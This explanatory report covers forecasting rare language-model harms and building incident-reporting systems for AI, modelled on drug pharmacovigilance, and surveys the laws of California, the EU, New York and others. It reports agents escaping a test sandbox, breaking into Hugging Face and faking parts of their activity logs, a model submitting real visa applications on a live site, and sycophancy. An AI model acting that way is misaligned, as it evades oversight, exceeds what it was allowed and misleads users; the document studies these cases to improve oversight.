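Because prompts differ so much, the worst one in a large population may be far worse than any in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how much worse. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces the behaviour, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to more prompts. Under their model, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example the factor is one half:

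| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

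The forecasts assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model, and it might fail if people used the product in a new way. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer took a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues' method could reduce the computation needed.

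#### Estimates without access to the weights

A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's service usually can't see the weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives extreme answers, using only the answers. The method finds the prompts with the most extreme answers, searches near them for prompts with more extreme ones, and multiplies the shares that pass each stage. For example, if 10% pass each of three stages and 30% of the last group reach the target, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 0.03%.

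The method needed as few as 200 answers, but Eshra and colleagues tried it only on excessively long and repetitive answers. The prompts are also artificial strings of words, so the estimates don't measure how often faults occur in real use. The estimates could still show whether fine-tuning made a fault more common on the same prompts.

### What counts as independent evidence

The sample-size formula and the rule of three both assume independent trials, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same text. In Miller's data, DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, those 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

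Rewordings and templates cause the same problem. Kaplan's six wordings of each question drew similar answers, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, his 180 prompts gave only as much information as about 60 independent ones. Han's 8,139 questions came from only 264 templates. Developers can account for this by resampling whole templates or by using clustered standard errors.

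Suppose a developer asks 30 questions 100 times each and sees no harm. If the harm depends mainly on the question, the repeats add little information, and the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. By the rule of three, as many as 10% of similar questions could still produce the harm.

Answers from one training run are also not independent evidence about the training method, so Han trained three copies per arm. If four copies are all free of some fault, the method could still produce it in up to 53% of runs, because at that rate the chance of four clean copies is $(1-0.53)^4$, or about 5%. Faults can vary between runs, as when some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with only one of two seeds.

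A company deciding whether to release one model can focus on that model and ask it more questions. A researcher who recommends the method to others needs more runs, and extra questions would not reduce the number required. If a score typically varies by 2 points between runs, ruling out a 2-point worsening takes about 21 runs per arm by the same formula as before. If it varies by 1 point, five or six are enough.

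## Collecting reports of harm after release

Drug regulators collect reports after a medicine goes on sale to find the harms that trials were too small to reveal. This is called pharmacovigilance. AI has some reporting rules, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for disasters, and they don't cover most side effects of alignment training.

### From a suspicion to a decision

Suppose a patient's skin turns yellow three weeks after she starts a new drug. Her doctor suspects the drug and tells the regulator or the manufacturer. This is a spontaneous report, which means nobody asked for it and the doctor doesn't have to prove that the drug was the cause.

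Staff then code the report using standard terms. If one doctor writes "jaundice" and another writes "yellow eyes", a computer can count the two together only if both are given the same term. The FDA uses the terms in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, and stores reports in an international format.

The FDA moved its drug reports from the FAERS database to the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026, according to its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* adds that AEMS also replaces the databases for vaccines and animal drugs, and that the FDA typically gets about 6 million reports a year. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so outsiders can spot a pattern sooner, but it is unclear how the FDA will check reports for credibility at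 that speed.

#### Detecting a signal

A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation. A simple way to find one is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares how large a share of the reports an event makes up for one drug and for all the others:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/n_1}{c/n_2}$$

Here $a$ of the $n_1$ reports about the new drug mention the event, as do $c$ of the $n_2$ reports about other drugs.

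| | Reports of jaundice | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Other drugs | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The PRR is 3.0/0.5, or 6, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 9. Under a common rule, a PRR of at least 2 is a signal if there are three or more reports and the result is unlikely to be due to chance, so this one would qualify easily.

The PRR doesn't account for how many people took the drug, so a PRR of 6 doesn't mean that the drug makes jaundice six times as likely. Thirty reports from 10,000 patients would be alarming and thirty from 10 million might not be, but the PRR is 6 either way.

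Most harms also go unreported. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory, as it is for some vaccine reactions. Underreporting would not affect the PRR if doctors reported the same fraction of every harm for every drug, because the fraction would cancel out, but in practice the fraction varies. Suppose the new drug's risk to the liver stays the same, but a newspaper story prompts doctors to send 30 more reports of jaundice. The drug now has 60 such reports out of 1,030, and the PRR rises to 11.7. If doctors instead send 1,000 more reports of nausea, jaundice accounts for 30 reports out of 2,000 and the PRR drops to 3.

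#### Deciding whether the drug was responsible

Investigators also assess individual cases. Many use the Naranjo scale, ten questions that a Canadian team published in 1981. An unknown answer scores zero.

| Question | Yes | No | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established the reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when she stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
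| Did it return when she took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | not tried |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | not tried |
| Was the drug in her blood at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | unknown |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | unknown |
| Had she reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence, such as a blood test, confirm it? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

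Her score is 6, so the drug is a probable cause. A score of 9 or more means a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and anything lower a doubtful one.

Recovery after stopping adds only one point, presumably because many illnesses clear up anyway. If the jaundice returned on a second exposure, that would add two points because it is harder to explain as coincidence, but few doctors would risk further liver damage by deliberately re-exposing a patient. The points are a convention, not a measured probability, and are mainly useful for making different assessors consider the same evidence.

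#### Acting on it

Every quarter, the FDA lists the potential signals it is evaluating, and stresses that a listing is not a finding that the drug caused the harm. After the evaluation, it may decide that no action is necessary, or it can require a new warning on the label, a plan for managing the risk, or more data. The drug may also come off the market.

### Reporting rules for AI in late 2026

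In a June 2025 report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a similar system for AI. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The state would begin with a tightly defined set of harms, so that many vague complaints didn't hide the important ones, and revise the definition as it learned. Reports would supplement randomised trials and other studies.

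One of their suggestions is that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This would work badly for side effects, because reports are most useful for the harms that testing missed. OpenAI, for example, tested its GPT-4o update in four ways and still released a model that flattered users.

#### California

California passed SB 53 three months later. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

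- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over a billion dollars, through routes such as weapons or cyberattacks
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

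Since January 2026, developers of the largest models have had to report these incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Members of the public can also report them.

The law's first major test came in the summer of 2026. During an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official told a hearing in August that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which might match the fourth kind of incident, except that it also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. By that standard, a gradual rise in flattery would not qualify either.

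Bommasani and colleagues wanted the definition of an incident to be revised regularly. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not of its definition of an incident.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the reporting template: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A company must report a death if it reasonably suspects that the model caused it. After the first report, the company sends updates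 every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. But Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that similar incidents may not be reportable in the future. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation.

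The Act has a separate duty for high-risk systems, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, though the Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone many of the rules for such systems. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that draft guidance counts significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. Side effects of alignment training seem to fit that description, but a malfunction is reportable only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the serious harms in the Act.

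#### Rules on the way

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. The state opened its reporting portal on 10 November 2026, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the public will also be able to use it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a separate New York law that restricts sycophantic chatbot responses to minors from June 2027. This law is more closely related to the side effects of alignment training, but it does not create a system for collecting reports.

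The US government has no binding reporting system yet. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website when it could not load a practice form. A White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). In November, Australia announced plans for mandatory notification. An Australian government review recommended considering reports of "misaligned behaviour", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), but the government has not published a draft law.

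#### Would a gradual side effect count?

An update could make a model agree with users' false beliefs five percentage points more often. Millions of people would get slightly worse advice, and one of them might end up in hospital after the model encouraged their delusion for weeks.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | The five-point rise | The hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force | no | almost certainly not |
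| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | in force | no | probably, as serious harm to mental health |
| New York, RAISE Act | starts 1 January 2027 | very unlikely | unlikely |
| US federal process | in design | unknown | unknown |
| Australia | planned | possibly | possibly |

The EU would therefore learn about the worst consequence of the side effect if the company found out about it. But a single case can't show whether the update made such cases more common. To find that out, somebody has to count milder cases too and compare the counts between versions.

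A slow trend is rarely an emergency, so gradual effects would fit better into a routine summary, perhaps every quarter, with urgent reports reserved for serious harm. If every behavioural change were a legal incident with a 72-hour deadline, regulators would receive more reports than they could handle, as Bommasani and colleagues fear.

### What a useful report would contain

SB 53 specifies four items for a report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A report that could help trace a side effect to its cause needs more information, including the model's version. An invented example follows.

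| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | exact checkpoint, system prompt and filters | the software |
| Training change | warmth training, new since the last version | the developer |
| Context | turn 34 of a chat about money, with memory on | the software, if the user consents |
| Behaviour | endorsed a poor business plan (code: sycophancy) | the user describes it, a reviewer codes it |
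| Severity | grade 2, moderate | the reviewer |
| Outcome | the user spent €8,000 on stock | the user |

The version recorded in each report should include the system prompt and filters, because a change in either can look like a change in the weights. This may have happened with the biology refusals that Weidener and colleagues counted. Severity and outcome need separate fields because the same reply can affect users very differently, seriously harming some while only amusing others. The list of codes also needs a free-text "other" category. Without one, a report of the science tutor recommending whisky would be filed under "off-topic", where it would be easy to miss.

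Users can't fill in the report's field for the training change, and most don't know there was one. Developers know, but may consider their training methods secret. They could give the regulator a confidential description of the change and the public a vaguer one. Even the vaguer version would be an improvement in California, where incident reports are exempt from the public records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

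### How a model differs from a drug

#### What makes AI harder

A company can give all its users a new model within days, which leaves no group on the old one for comparison. New drugs usually do have a comparison group, because doctors prescribe them gradually while other patients keep taking older ones. If complaints double after a new model is released, the model may be worse, or people may be complaining more because they have read that it is worse.

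Developers also replace model versions quickly, which leaves little time to collect reports. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and users report one case in 1,000, which makes one report per 100 million conversations. At 500 million conversations a week, collecting the 30 reports in the jaundice example would take six weeks. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.7 after 41 days, so a harm this rare might be detected only around the time the model was replaced.

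Unlike a drug, which usually has one active ingredient or a few known ones, a model update combines many changes, as GPT-4o's did. A report of harm can therefore at best be linked to the update as a whole.

People rarely complain about a side effect they enjoy, a problem that drug safety has only in a milder form. Users are annoyed at once by an unnecessary refusal, but they enjoy flattery and don't notice a confident error until it causes trouble. Spontaneous reports will therefore over-represent over-refusal relative to sycophancy and overconfidence, and a company that trained its model to minimise complaints could make it more agreeable. To detect sycophancy and overconfidence, developers need to have reviewers grade a random sample of conversations.

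Harm is hardest to track in models with public weights. Anyone can modify them and run them privately, so nobody knows how many people use each version. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. Such reporting would help with serious incidents, but a reporter may not know what training the model has had since its release.

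#### What makes AI easier

A company that runs its own model can randomise the rollout. Suppose it gives the new version to 10 million randomly chosen users and keeps another 10 million on the old one for two weeks. If the first group sends 90 complaints of flattery and the second sends 30, the ratio is 3, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 4.5. Unlike the PRR, this ratio compares complaints per user, because the company knows how many people are in each group. If users don't know which version they have, publicity and under-reporting should affect both groups about equally.

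The company should divide the number of harm reports by the number of users it assigned to each group, not by the number of conversations. A flattering model may lead people to have more conversations, which would lower its rate of reports per conversation and make it look safer. As the GPT-4o case showed, the company also has to measure harm and not just approval.

Randomised rollouts may miss very rare harms even when the groups are large, and two weeks is too short to detect a harm that develops over months. They also expose some people to a possible harm for the sake of the comparison, although releasing the model to everyone would expose more.

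Developers can also repeat the exposure to answer the Naranjo question about reintroduction. Doctors seldom do this because it puts a patient at risk, but developers can replay a reported conversation without that risk, 100 times on the new model and 100 times on the old one. If the new model endorses the bad business plan in 40 replies and the old one in 5, the difference between the versions is very unlikely to be chance. To find which training change is responsible, the developer can replay the conversation on copies trained without each suspect change, if it kept such copies or can afford to train them.

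Replays can mislead in two ways. First, by turn 34 the conversation already contains 33 turns of flattery from the new model, and the old model may continue it, so the developer should also replay from several earlier points. Second, replaying only complaints about the new model selects conversations in which that model did badly. The developer therefore also needs complaints about the old model, and a randomised rollout provides complaints about both.

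All this requires developers to keep old versions working, with their system prompts and filters, for some time after retiring them, because an old version is the best control to compare a new one against.

### Privacy and the incentive not to look

The conversations most worth investigating are often the most private. If a model encouraged a user's delusion, the user may also have told it about an illness, a marriage and an employer. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest asking users to donate their data or analysing data in ways that preserve privacy. A report button could ask for consent to store and replay that one conversation. This could bias the sample, because users who agree may differ from those who don't, and the most distressed users may be the least likely to press the button.

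Companies could also do the replays internally and release only the counts. That protects users, but outsiders then have to trust the company's grading, which an auditor could check with access to a small sample. Stein and colleagues also recommend that governments request figures on how many people use each application and how much they use it. These would supply the missing denominators without revealing any conversations. Companies may resist sharing even these figures, since they are valuable to competitors.

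Incentives are probably the harder problem. In California, the 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. New York's reporting period can also start when a company learns facts that make an incident reasonable to suspect, but that still depends on the company learning those facts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed escapes from testing environments. The others may have had no escapes, or may not have disclosed them.

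California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The company says the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major lab has identified. Other developers could conclude from the case that hiding incidents is risky, but they could also conclude that finding them is risky.

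One remedy is the aviation system that Bommasani and colleagues describe, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator so that pilots have less to fear from admitting a mistake. The Australian review also recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Confidentiality makes sense for near misses and early signals, but it shouldn't extend to a company that knew its model was hurting people and kept it running.

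Confidentiality only helps if someone is looking for harms, so the rules should also require monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring, but only for serious security incidents during training and evaluation. For behavioural side effects, a regulator could require large developers to grade a random sample of conversations from each version and publish both the sample size and the number of harms found. A company that found 40 cases of its model endorsing a delusion in a million conversations would then look more careful than one that found none in a thousand. By the rule of three, the second company's rate could be as high as 3,000 in a million.
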